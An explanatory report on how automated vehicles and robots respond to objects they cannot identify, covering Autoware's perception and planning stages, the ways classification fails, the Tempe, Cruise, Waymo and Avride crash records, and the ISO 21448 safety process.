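# Handling unknown hazards by coarse category in automated vehicles and robots

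## What does a vehicle or robot do with an object it cannot identify?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driving. It has to detect the things around the vehicle, and most systems also sort them into classes such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, because an object's class helps predict what it will do next. Developers train the software on labelled examples from a finite list of classes, so a vehicle will eventually meet an unknown object, one for which the training data had no class, such as a loose mattress, an escaped horse or a parade float. Mobile robots in warehouses and on pavements have the same problem. One proposal is to place such an object in a coarse category, a broad group such as "animate" or "static" that covers many specific classes, and to choose the response based on that category rather than keep trying to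 name the object.

Waymo (2019), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described its vehicles encountering a group of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes dancing on a street corner at Halloween. The company wrote that its system recognises that something strange is going on and that the vehicle proceeds more cautiously, but it did not explain how this works. An inflatable costume hides many of the features that distinguish a pedestrian, including the legs and the outline of the head and shoulders, which makes the dancers harder to recognise as people. The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, makes it possible to trace how its software would process such a dancer stage by stage, though Waymo's system will differ in the details.

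### From sensor data to a braking decision

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, describe the usual design as four components in sequence: perception, prediction, planning and control. Detection is the first of several steps in perception. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, version 2.0.0 of the software runs two methods in parallel on the output of the lidar, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of points. A neural network looks for shapes that resemble the classes in its training data, while a much simpler routine removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest by proximity. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists this clustering as a way to detect objects without labels.

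An inflated dinosaur returns a solid clump of points, so the clustering should detect it even if the network does not. But a filter then discards clusters outside the mapped lanes, so if the network misses a dancer on the pavement, the dancer is added to the list of objects only when they step into the road. The planner, however, also receives the raw obstacle points.

Autoware passes classification labels along in a message format built for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for robot software. ROS's *ObjectClassification* lists twelve labels. Eight are ordinary kinds: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian and animal. The other four are "unknown", "hazard" (anything that can endanger automated driving), "over-drivable" (things such as a leaf) and "under-drivable" (things such as an overpass). Some sensors do some of the classification themselves. The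 data format for one Continental radar, ROS's *ContinentalArs548Object*, has a score from 0 to 100 for each of eight classes, including animal, hazard and unknown.

Tracking links the detections over time. Sun (2025), an engineer at the driverless-car company Motional, explains in *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy* that a detector finds objects in a single frame, whereas a tracker gives each object a lasting identity and so builds up its trajectory. The label matters at this stage because the tracker in Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* has separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, passenger cars, large vehicles and unknown objects. A motion model is a set of assumptions about how a thing can move, for example that a car cannot slide sideways but a person can step in any direction. By default the tracker estimates the velocity of an unknown object but does not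 pass the estimate on. Version 2.0.0 of Autoware uses a static-type tracker for the "hazard" label, so labelling an object as dangerous also brings in an assumption about its motion.

Prediction depends even more heavily on the label. In an older build of Autoware's *map_based_prediction*, the label is a required input. The software predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the lane and that people will move in a straight line. Near a crosswalk, it adds a path to the other side for pedestrians and bicycles only, in case they mean to cross. It therefore forecasts a possible crossing for a dancer who pauses at the kerb if the dancer is labelled "pedestrian", but not if the label is "unknown".

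Then the planner chooses a path and a speed. Autoware's *Road User Stop* describes a planner module that stops the vehicle for road users on or near its path, with a default gap of five metres. By default, the module stops for pedestrians and bicycles but not for motorcycles or unknown objects. The vehicle can still stop for unknown objects using a more general Autoware module, which has a separate sideways margin for them. In Autoware's *Obstacle Slow Down*, the passing speed and side clearance can also vary with the type of object and whether it is moving.

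The label also indicates how much harm a collision would do. "Over-drivable" implies little or no harm. At the other end of the scale, ROS's *EntityCategory*, a message format for robot simulators, separates humans from other moving things because safety constraints often treat them as a special case. False alarms can also be dangerous, since braking hard for nothing can cause a rear-end crash, and Autoware leaves newspapers, plastic bags, smoke and water splashes off its list of obstacles. Cardboard and wood count as road debris. A tarpaulin flapping in the wind falls between these two groups, and the right response depends on its weight and what lies under it.

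Shah and colleagues built a planner that makes the link from forecast to path explicit. For each nearby object the prediction stage supplies an expected future position μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which measures how widely the alternatives spread. The planner draws the ellipse of positions y that satisfy

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β,

with β chosen so that the object's centre lies inside with a set probability. It then enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of the two vehicles and keeps its own centre outside the result. For a probability of 95%, β is about 5.99, and the ellipse reaches about 2.45 standard deviations from the expected position. A standard deviation of half a metre thus adds 1.2 metres of clearance. One of 1.5 metres adds 3.7 metres, about the width of a traffic lane.

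An object's label affects the forecast of how it will move. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed that labelling a car as a pedestrian sharply increased a forecasting model's uncertainty, enough to force a sudden change in the automated vehicle's plan. With the correct label, the forecast was orderly. Some developers now train a single network to do several of these stages at once, so the class has no separate place in the software and, as Ivanovic and colleagues point out, its influence becomes harder to inspect.

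### Four ways identification fails

Most of these difficulties come from how developers train the networks. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) defines closed-set conditions as those in which the classes that appear in use are exactly the classes in the training data. Streets are open-set because new classes appear there. A closed-set classifier has no output for an object from a new class. It spreads its confidence over the classes it has, and its scores are not calibrated probabilities, so it can label a strange object a "car" with a high score.

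More training data helps, but it cannot cover every object a vehicle will meet. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, invited employees to bring their costumed children to a party so that the sensors could record them, according to IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015). The project wanted its cars to recognize a child in a tall pointed hat as a child and not as a go-cart with an antenna. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) begins with a driver who sees a small black creature ahead, checks over one shoulder, signals and changes lanes, and learns only afterwards that it was a raccoon. To avoid it, the driver needed to know only where it was and roughly what kind of thing it was.

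When a machine falls short of this, it does so in one of four ways, and each has different consequences downstream.

The vehicle or robot may fail to detect the object. Wong and colleagues describe one cause: training images contain unlabelled objects, and a network that proposes regions and then classifies them may learn to suppress such objects as background. If perception misses an object, the system does not track it or forecast its motion, and the planner cannot brake for it. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *UNCOVER* that this is potentially worse than a wrong label, because a vehicle that mistakes a dangerous object for a traffic participant may still plan in much the same way as it would with the correct label. They did not measure this, and the argument holds only if the wrong label is a cautious one, unlike "over-drivable" for a rock.

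The software may detect the object but assign it to the wrong known class. In data Lyft released from 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, Ivanovic and colleagues found a pedestrian labeled "car", even though the person was standing right beside the data-collection vehicle, waiting to cross. The class probabilities in that data were nearly always close to 100% for one class, even for objects whose labels later changed. A rule that reacts only to low confidence would therefore have caught few of these errors.

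The software may mark the object as unknown. This is the most accurate of the four outcomes, and it is common. In the Lyft data, 71.8% of the tracked objects were labeled "unknown". In a second dataset, which Ivanovic and colleagues collected in Tokyo with a different perception system, the share was 0.1%. This large gap probably reflects differences between the two systems more than between the two cities. The label "unknown" therefore has no fixed meaning from one vehicle to the next, and a planner that handles unknown objects badly in one system may rarely encounter them in another.

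Finally, the label may keep changing. In the Lyft data, 2.1% of objects changed their most likely class while under observation. Most switches were between "unknown" and a known class, but 14,500 objects went from one known class to another. Ivanovic and colleagues tried taking a majority vote over half a second, but this corrected only 1–3% of cases because most of the wrong labels lasted longer than that. A switch can also break the track. Autoware's default matching table separates unknown objects, vehicles, and a combined group of pedestrians and two-wheelers. By that table, a new detection labelled "pedestrian" cannot continue a track labelled "unknown", so the object starts again with a new identity and no movement history. Unstable labels preceded the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

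One remedy for wrong and unstable labels is to pass on the probabilities of all the classes instead of only the most likely class. Shah and colleagues compared a forecasting model that receives these probabilities with one that doesn't. On the Tokyo data, the average error of the best of five three-second forecasts was 0.63 metres with the probabilities and 0.72 metres without them. They also report better driving in simulation, but the simulation benchmark supplies no class probabilities, so that result is weaker evidence about labels. Probabilities over a fixed list of classes also don't address the first failure.

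All of these cases can occur without a broken component, so safety engineers treat them under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the field that deals with hazards from a system's limits.

### What the coarse categories mean

An animate object is alive and able to move by itself, whether or not it is moving now. A static object is not moving, and the planner assumes that it will stay where it is. A vulnerable road user (VRU) is a person in traffic without a vehicle body for protection, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a wheelchair user. These are not rival labels on one scale. They answer different questions, and the answers come apart for quite ordinary objects:

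| Object | Can it move by itself? | Is it moving now? | Would a collision injure it? | Can it damage the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer in a dinosaur costume | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little |
| Sleeping dog | Yes | No | Yes | A little |
| Standing cow | Yes | No | Yes | Badly |
| Parked delivery robot | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tarpaulin in the wind | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Concrete block | No | No | No | Badly |

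The delivery robot and the dog show why "static" and "inanimate" need to stay separate. The robot will always be inanimate, but "static" is a prediction about its motion that stops being true when the next order comes in. Autoware labels an object "static" when its measured speed is below a threshold, so the dog, the robot and the concrete block would all qualify, even though the dog is animate. The label describes their current motion correctly, but it is a poor prediction for the dog and the robot because both can start moving.

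Industry has used categories of this breadth for years. IndustryWeek reported that Google's 2015 car sorted everything into pedestrian, cycle, vehicle or other object, and used the result to predict behaviour. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for a driving toolkit from about 2020, describes one marker for obstacles that can move and another for whether they are moving now. It also provides for undefined objects, both animate and static. NVIDIA's "animate" includes vehicles, which the biological sense excludes, so the parked robot could be animate in NVIDIA's terms but inanimate in ordinary ones. The toolkit also has a label for regions that NVIDIA glosses as "could be static/animate, don't know which". It divides animals by size, from cats and squirrels to horses and moose, which has little to do with whether they can move but greatly affects what a collision would do to the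 car.

Cityscapes, a set of street images widely used in training, has a "dynamic" class for things that might be gone by the next day, hour or minute, such as bins, bags, wheelchairs and animals. Schmarje and colleagues used it as a source of unknown objects for testing. This grouping may be useful for making maps, but it gives a planner almost no information about how fast to pass an object.

### The candidate rules

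What a system does when it cannot identify an object well enough for its normal response is its fallback behaviour. Five rules for it are in contention:

- Respond by coarse category: the software decides whether the object is, for example, animate, static or a VRU, and each category has its own speed, clearance and braking rule.
- Treat all unknown objects as obstacles of one kind: the vehicle keeps clear of anything solid, whatever it may be.
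- Treat all unknown objects as people: the vehicle gives each of them the clearance and the priority that it would give a pedestrian.
- Name the object with a larger model: the software passes the image to a model with much broader training than the detector and acts on the name that comes back.
- Ask a remote human: the vehicle slows or stops while an operator looks at the camera images and advises it on how to proceed.

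A vehicle can combine them, for instance by slowing as it would for a person until an operator answers.

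## What have crashes and recalls shown about unidentified objects?

Two crashes have left a detailed public record of how an automated driving system (ADS) labelled a person from moment to moment. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged one along a street in San Francisco in 2023. In both cases the software had a "pedestrian" class, so neither woman was strictly an unknown object, but it failed to maintain a correct label and had to act without one. For most other collisions, the public record consists only of news coverage and the short reports and recall notices that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

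### A wrong label that kept changing: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) was travelling at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph and she died. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions from the vehicle's data in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

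Uber's software labeled each object as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. It generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it could do the same for a bicycle. It forecast the object's path from this goal and the object's past positions. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the SUV's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its past positions.

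| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | Response of the SUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and travelling along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
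| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The SUV did lose a little speed during these seconds, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

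The software mispredicted her motion in two ways. Just after each change of label, it had no past positions for her, so it usually forecast that she would stand still. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history of positions, the software applied that label's goal and forecast that she would travel along the lane like traffic. It did not place her in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

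Another part of the design then delayed the response. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

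### What "may be a person" would have changed

Uber's software had a coarse category, "other", for objects it could not identify, but it predicted that those objects would not move. It could instead have treated every "other" near the road as a possible person and slowed down. The label first appeared 5.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 100 metres away. Stopping from 45 mph within Uber's own braking limits takes about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes, and the SUV did not get that close until about 2.2 seconds before impact. A cautious response to "other" could therefore have prevented the crash if it had started within about three seconds of the label first appearing.

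But the software labelled her a vehicle for much of those three seconds, and a rule for possible people would have switched off whenever it did. Merging pedestrians and cyclists into a single VRU category would have helped even less, because most of the switches were between "vehicle" and "other". To be reliable, the rule would have needed to keep the more cautious category for a while after the label changed.

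Keeping the object's history would have helped, even without a new category. With one continuous track, the software could have measured the object's sideways movement towards the SUV's lane. Uber made this change after the crash. The Tempe crash is therefore weaker evidence for coarse categories than it first appears, because a planner with that track might have avoided the woman without classifying her.

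Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that one would cross there only from measured velocities, and only while it kept detecting the person and labelling them a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. If the label had switched between "pedestrian" and "other", the software would probably still have predicted that she would not move.

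A better category also wouldn't have changed how the system was designed to handle emergencies. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results suggest that a modest reduction in speed could have saved her even after all the earlier mistakes. Uber has since changed its software to brake as hard as it is allowed to, even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

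The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the driving time. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that the system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, which makes the crash a typical SOTIF case.

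### A pole classed as harmless

In May 2024 a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was on board and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles, which in practice meant reporting an update that it had already installed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision could happen when four conditions were met at once:

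- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the vehicle would have reacted to and avoided.

The vehicle must have detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. The error was in its estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which Autoware's "over-drivable" label also describes. Waymo did not explain how it calculates the score or why the score was low, and it entered "not reported" in the form's cause field.

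A utility pole is an ordinary object, and the software could have avoided it without identifying it. The recall is therefore evidence against assuming that broad judgements are safe because they are easier to make than specific ones. The error also made a collision more likely, whereas mistaking the pole for a person would probably have made the robotaxi stop or go around it. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and also updated the map, so that a mapped road edge would keep vehicles away from a pole even if the score was wrong again.

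### The right category with the wrong response

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, already used a rule much like the one that might have helped in Tempe. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's review of the crash, which included a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two documents' timelines and drew safety lessons from them in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

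The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for about 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her, and had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. It lost continuous track of her two seconds before it hit her itself. After that it labelled her a pedestrian only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before impact. A moment later it braked anyway, because its sensors detected something in the road directly ahead and the software treated the object as a possible vulnerable road user. Koopman counts this braking among the things that went right.

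The robotaxi braked too late to make much difference, slowing only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her. Cruise called this first impact unavoidable. Exponent's calculations support that claim for a human driver, who would probably have needed more than a second just to react. But Exponent also found that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The cautious category worked as designed, but the vehicle responded to her about half a second too late.

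After an impact, Cruise's software sorted the object the vehicle had hit into one of two groups, either motor vehicles and other large objects or vulnerable road users and small objects. Unclassified objects went into the second group, so Exponent concluded that the unstable label did not affect what the robotaxi did next. The coarse category worked as its supporters intend, because the vehicle still treated the woman as a person after it could no longer recognise her as one.

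The robotaxi still dragged her, because its response also depended on where the impact had occurred. Using an inaccurate track of her position, the software classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to respond to this kind of side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane rather than making an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The vehicle set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. Her lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The robotaxi finally stopped because her body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving capability.

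Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move by itself after hitting an unclassified object that is presumed to be a person. Before it moves at all, it should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, and give remote staff time to look. The software therefore has to estimate where the person is as well as assign the right category, and Cruise's response depended on a poor estimate of that location. Cruise later updated the software and recalled 950 vehicles.

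In a much less serious collision on 27 December 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi turning right in Los Angeles hit a Serve Robotics pavement delivery robot. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), a Waymo spokesperson said that the system had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object and had braked hard before hitting it at 4 mph.

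Waymo did not mention the classification or the braking in its account to the regulator, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9560* (2025). Waymo said the robot was crossing against a red hand signal and stopped in the leftmost lane of the street the robotaxi was entering. The robotaxi began to turn into the rightmost lane, and the robot started moving again. TechCrunch reported instead that the robot paused at the kerb. TechCrunch also wrote that neither machine was damaged, while Waymo told NHTSA that both were.

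"Inanimate" was the correct category for the robot, but an inanimate object can still move. Serve said that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot at the time, so in effect a person was deciding when it would move. Waymo has not said what its software forecast while the robot was stopped. The software may have assumed that the robot would stay there, or it may have allowed for a restart and misjudged the gap. Waymo told TechCrunch that its vehicles are more cautious around pedestrians and children, so the car would probably have given more room to a person who stopped halfway across. The risk of injury justifies that difference, but the chance that a stopped object will start moving again does not.

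### Objects the vehicle may never have detected

Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. No one was injured. The last collision was on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the software it credits with greatly reducing the problem.

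Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributed the collisions to how the vehicle detected the object or how it responded to the detection. A chain across a driveway is thin and may return few lidar points, so the vehicle could have missed it. It could also have detected something and wrongly decided that it could drive through. A coarse category such as "solid and static" would help only if the vehicle had detected the object.

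The same uncertainty applies to KitKat, a cat that a Waymo killed in San Francisco's Mission District on 27 October 2025. Waymo said the cat had darted under the vehicle as it was pulling away, according to Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site. That would have left little time for any rule about categories to work. But Mission Local (2025) reported that surveillance video released in December showed the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off.

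Waymo has not published what its sensors recorded. They may never have detected the cat, or the software may have detected it going under the car and then lost track of it, much as Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian. Koopman notes that the body of the Cruise vehicle blocked its lidar's view of the area close to and underneath it, and other robotaxis probably have similar blind spots. Labelling the cat "animate" as it approached would have helped only if the software had also kept a record that an animal had gone under the car and not come out. A week after KitKat's death, another Waymo hit a small unleashed dog, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

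Two collisions with debris show how the same kind of object can lead to different failures. Both happened in Dallas in March 2026 and involved vehicles run by Avride, which offers rides there through Uber's app. NHTSA's *Report 31101-14650* describes a vehicle that drove at 23 mph into a road sign lying in the middle of its lane. The vehicle may not have detected the sign, or it may have classified the sign as flat enough to drive over. NHTSA's *Report 31101-14647* describes a vehicle that detected a fallen sign and moved into the next lane to avoid it, but moved too late or not far enough, so its right front corner hit the sign.

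### Crashes in which the category hardly mattered

Two months later, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE26003) into about 200 Avride vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Agency staff watched video of each crash and saw vehicles changing lanes into other cars, failing to slow for stopped or slow-moving traffic, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. An Avride employee was in the driver's seat in every crash.

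One of the stationary objects was a dumpster. According to NHTSA's *Report 31101-13621* (2026), the vehicle was going straight at 17 mph when its right side touched the dumpster's left side. The side contact suggests that the vehicle left too little room while passing. It should have stayed further away whether it classified the object as "dumpster", "static" or "unknown obstacle". Before the Tempe crash, an Uber test vehicle had a similar collision with a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane.

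Naming the object would have helped even less in another Avride crash. NHTSA's *Report 31101-13624* describes a vehicle moving into the right lane at 7 mph and hitting a heavy truck that was already there. Trucks are familiar objects on the road, and the vehicle needed to yield to this one. NHTSA wrote that the Avride crashes may reflect "inappropriate assertiveness" and insufficient competence at the driving tasks involved. It did not raise misclassification as a possible cause.

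Avride recalled its software on 223 vehicles in August 2026, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers only sideways manoeuvres towards vehicles in the next lane. The company said its software could carry out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", and it fixed this by restricting lane changes. The recall does not cover the collisions with the dumpster and other stationary objects, so they still have no public explanation.

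### What crash reports cannot show

A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes involving an ADS. The companies write the descriptions themselves, typically in a single paragraph about who was moving where and what touched what. The public descriptions of the Serve and dumpster collisions do not include the software's label for the object, its confidence in that label or its forecast. Waymo's system classed the Serve robot as inanimate, a detail that became public only because a journalist asked.

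This makes it hard to count failures by type. A missed object and an object wrongly judged harmless can produce the same report. The report of an Avride vehicle driving straight into a fallen sign, for example, could describe either. More is known about the Tempe and Cruise crashes because they were so serious. The NTSB obtained Uber's data for its investigation, and Cruise published its review after California had suspended its permits. Much less detail is available about minor collisions with chains, signs and animals, although these may be closer to the everyday problem of unidentified objects.

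The reports also leave out every encounter that ended without contact. Waymo's two sets of chain and gate collisions total 16, but nobody outside the company knows how many chains and gates its vehicles met in those two years. The collision rate would be one in a hundred if they met 1,600, and one in a hundred thousand if they met 1.6 million. The crash reports are consistent with both rates, which would lead to very different conclusions about the software.

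For the same reason, crash reports contain little evidence of rules that work. Cruise's practice of presuming that an unclassified object could be a person may have prevented other collisions, but the reports would not show them. The drawbacks of caution are just as hard to see, since there is nothing to report when a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag unless another vehicle runs into it.

Companies hold some of the missing evidence. When Avride reviewed its crashes for NHTSA, it also examined its data on near misses and on disengagements, in which the ADS stopped driving and a human took over. Records like these could show how often a vehicle avoided something it could not identify, provided the company also kept the labels its software assigned at the time.

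## What do safety standards and laws require for unforeseen hazards?

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Uber's vehicle in Tempe had no such fault. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the hazards that remain when everything works as built, including those from the limits of a sensor or an algorithm. Companies mostly follow it voluntarily, but it has some legal weight in Europe because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the people who assess an ADS to be competent in the standard's 2019 forerunner.

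### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | An adult uses a crosswalk and the vehicle stops |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Low sun blinds the camera as a cyclist crosses |
| 3 | No | Yes | The software ignores a skateboarder in the road |
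| 4 | No | No | A strange sculpture stands well away from the road |

Developers move scenarios out of area 3 (unknown and hazardous) by discovering them, and out of area 2 (known and hazardous) by changing the system or restricting where it drives. Nobody can list the scenarios still in area 3, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process clause by clause. Developers specify the system and look for hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle, such as braking when nothing is there. They can set a behaviour aside only if every hazard it might cause is either generally controllable or harmless. For the rest, they define an acceptance criterion, the level of risk above which the system would be unreasonably dangerous.

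They then search for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction or a failure to react. If the risk looks too high, they modify the system and begin again. Otherwise they test it in known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for example by driving in ordinary traffic and running long trials with a fleet. After release, they monitor the vehicles to check, among other things, whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

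Developers translate an acceptance criterion into a validation target, a value they can test against. In the standard's worked example, the criterion is that an emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions, and the validation target is a distance that test vehicles have to drive. This criterion limits how cautious a vehicle can be with unknown objects, since braking hard for every unidentified bag would violate it. Ignoring unidentified objects would violate a separate criterion for collisions.

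*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists four principles developers can use to justify a criterion, including that a system should be at least as good as what it replaces and that its benefits should outweigh any new risks. The severity scale it describes counts only injuries to people, so a collision that kills a cat and endangers no people would probably be rated as causing no harm, and developers could set it aside at the start.

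### One unknown object, step by step

Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *PCICF*, repeat the standard's own example of an unknown hazardous scenario. A detection algorithm ignores a person on a skateboard because she moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. If the training data had no class for skateboarders, she is also an unknown object. Her case could go through the process like this:

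1. A test vehicle fails to slow for her and its safety driver brakes. Until then, the scenario was in area 3.
2. Engineers replay the recording. The triggering condition is a person moving at 12 km/h, and the weakness behind it is a filter that discards fast-moving people as false detections. The scenario moves to area 2.
3. The engineers judge that a collision could kill her and that she might be unable to get out of the way, so they cannot set the hazard aside.
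4. They remove the filter and retrain the detector. Until the new version is ready, they keep the vehicles away from streets where people skate.
5. They test the new version with skateboarders of different heights, at different speeds and in different light. If the results meet the validation target, the remaining risk is acceptable and they can treat the scenario as belonging to area 1.
6. After release, they watch for further near misses.

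The engineers can use one discovery to protect against several related failures if they describe the problem broadly in step 2. If they write "a person moving at up to 30 km/h by any means" instead of "skateboarder", they also have to test for people on roller skates and electric unicycles, who might otherwise remain in area 3. A broad category could not have helped the first skateboarder, because the algorithm discarded her before the software could assign any category.

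### When a foreseen category counts as knowledge

An unknown scenario is one that the developers have not identified, whether or not the objects in it are familiar. The pedestrian in Tempe was a familiar kind of object in a scenario that Uber's design had left out. A known scenario can also include unknown objects. For example, developers can list "unidentified animate object ahead" as a scenario and prepare a response that would suit a tapir, even if the training data contained no tapirs.

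This is progress if the right response does not depend on the species. Developers can choose a speed and a clearance, keep several kinds of animal out of the training data, and measure how the vehicle responds to those animals. The system could fail this test, so passing it is evidence that the system works.

Without such a test, the entry on the list is mostly a new label for what the developers do not know. The entry applies only if the software has detected the tapir and judged it to be animate, and either step could fail. The triggering condition would be something more specific, such as a dark coat at night or standing still for a long time. Until somebody finds that condition, the hazardous scenario remains in area 3. Waymo's engineers must have known that their vehicles would meet utility poles, but they could not infer from this that the software would give one in Phoenix a low damage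 score.

Good test results on some kinds of object may not carry over to others. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar systems that detect cars, a familiar kind of object. They set limits on the share of accepted detections that could be wrong, and chose uncertainty thresholds that met those limits in one condition. When they applied the same thresholds at greater distances or in rain, the share of wrong detections exceeded some of the limits, counting each lidar frame as a separate observation.

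However, consecutive frames are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, they found that two widely used datasets were too small to show that any limit was met. They also found no clear failures. This shows how hard it is to establish whether a result for cars in clear weather holds in rain, and a result for dogs and deer is at best weak evidence about tapirs.

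### What the other standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, addresses part of this problem. Patel and Jung explain that if an AI component meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, developers must identify this limitation and report it to the larger system's developers. For example, if a classifier could tell animate objects from static ones only when they were taller than half a metre, the planner's designers would need to know that and find another way to handle shorter ones. Gu and colleagues note that the specification also covers whether the training and test data include enough variety in people's sizes, ages and poses.

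Abbaspour and colleagues warn that developers may leave some AI components out of this analysis. ISO 26262 has a "quality management" rating for components whose faults need no special safety requirements, and some engineers assume that these components cannot cause the hazards that ISO 21448 covers. The paper's counterexample is a perception component that wrongly judges a road suitable for hands-off driving. Developers could overlook a routine for sorting leftover objects in the same way.

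ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing a complete ADS. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of it that suggested about as much road testing for level 3 systems, which let the driver stop watching the road, as for current level 2 systems, which don't. They point out that the level 2 method of calculating test distance would give distances too long to drive for higher levels. Road testing on the scale the draft suggested therefore could not by itself show that little risk remains in area 3.

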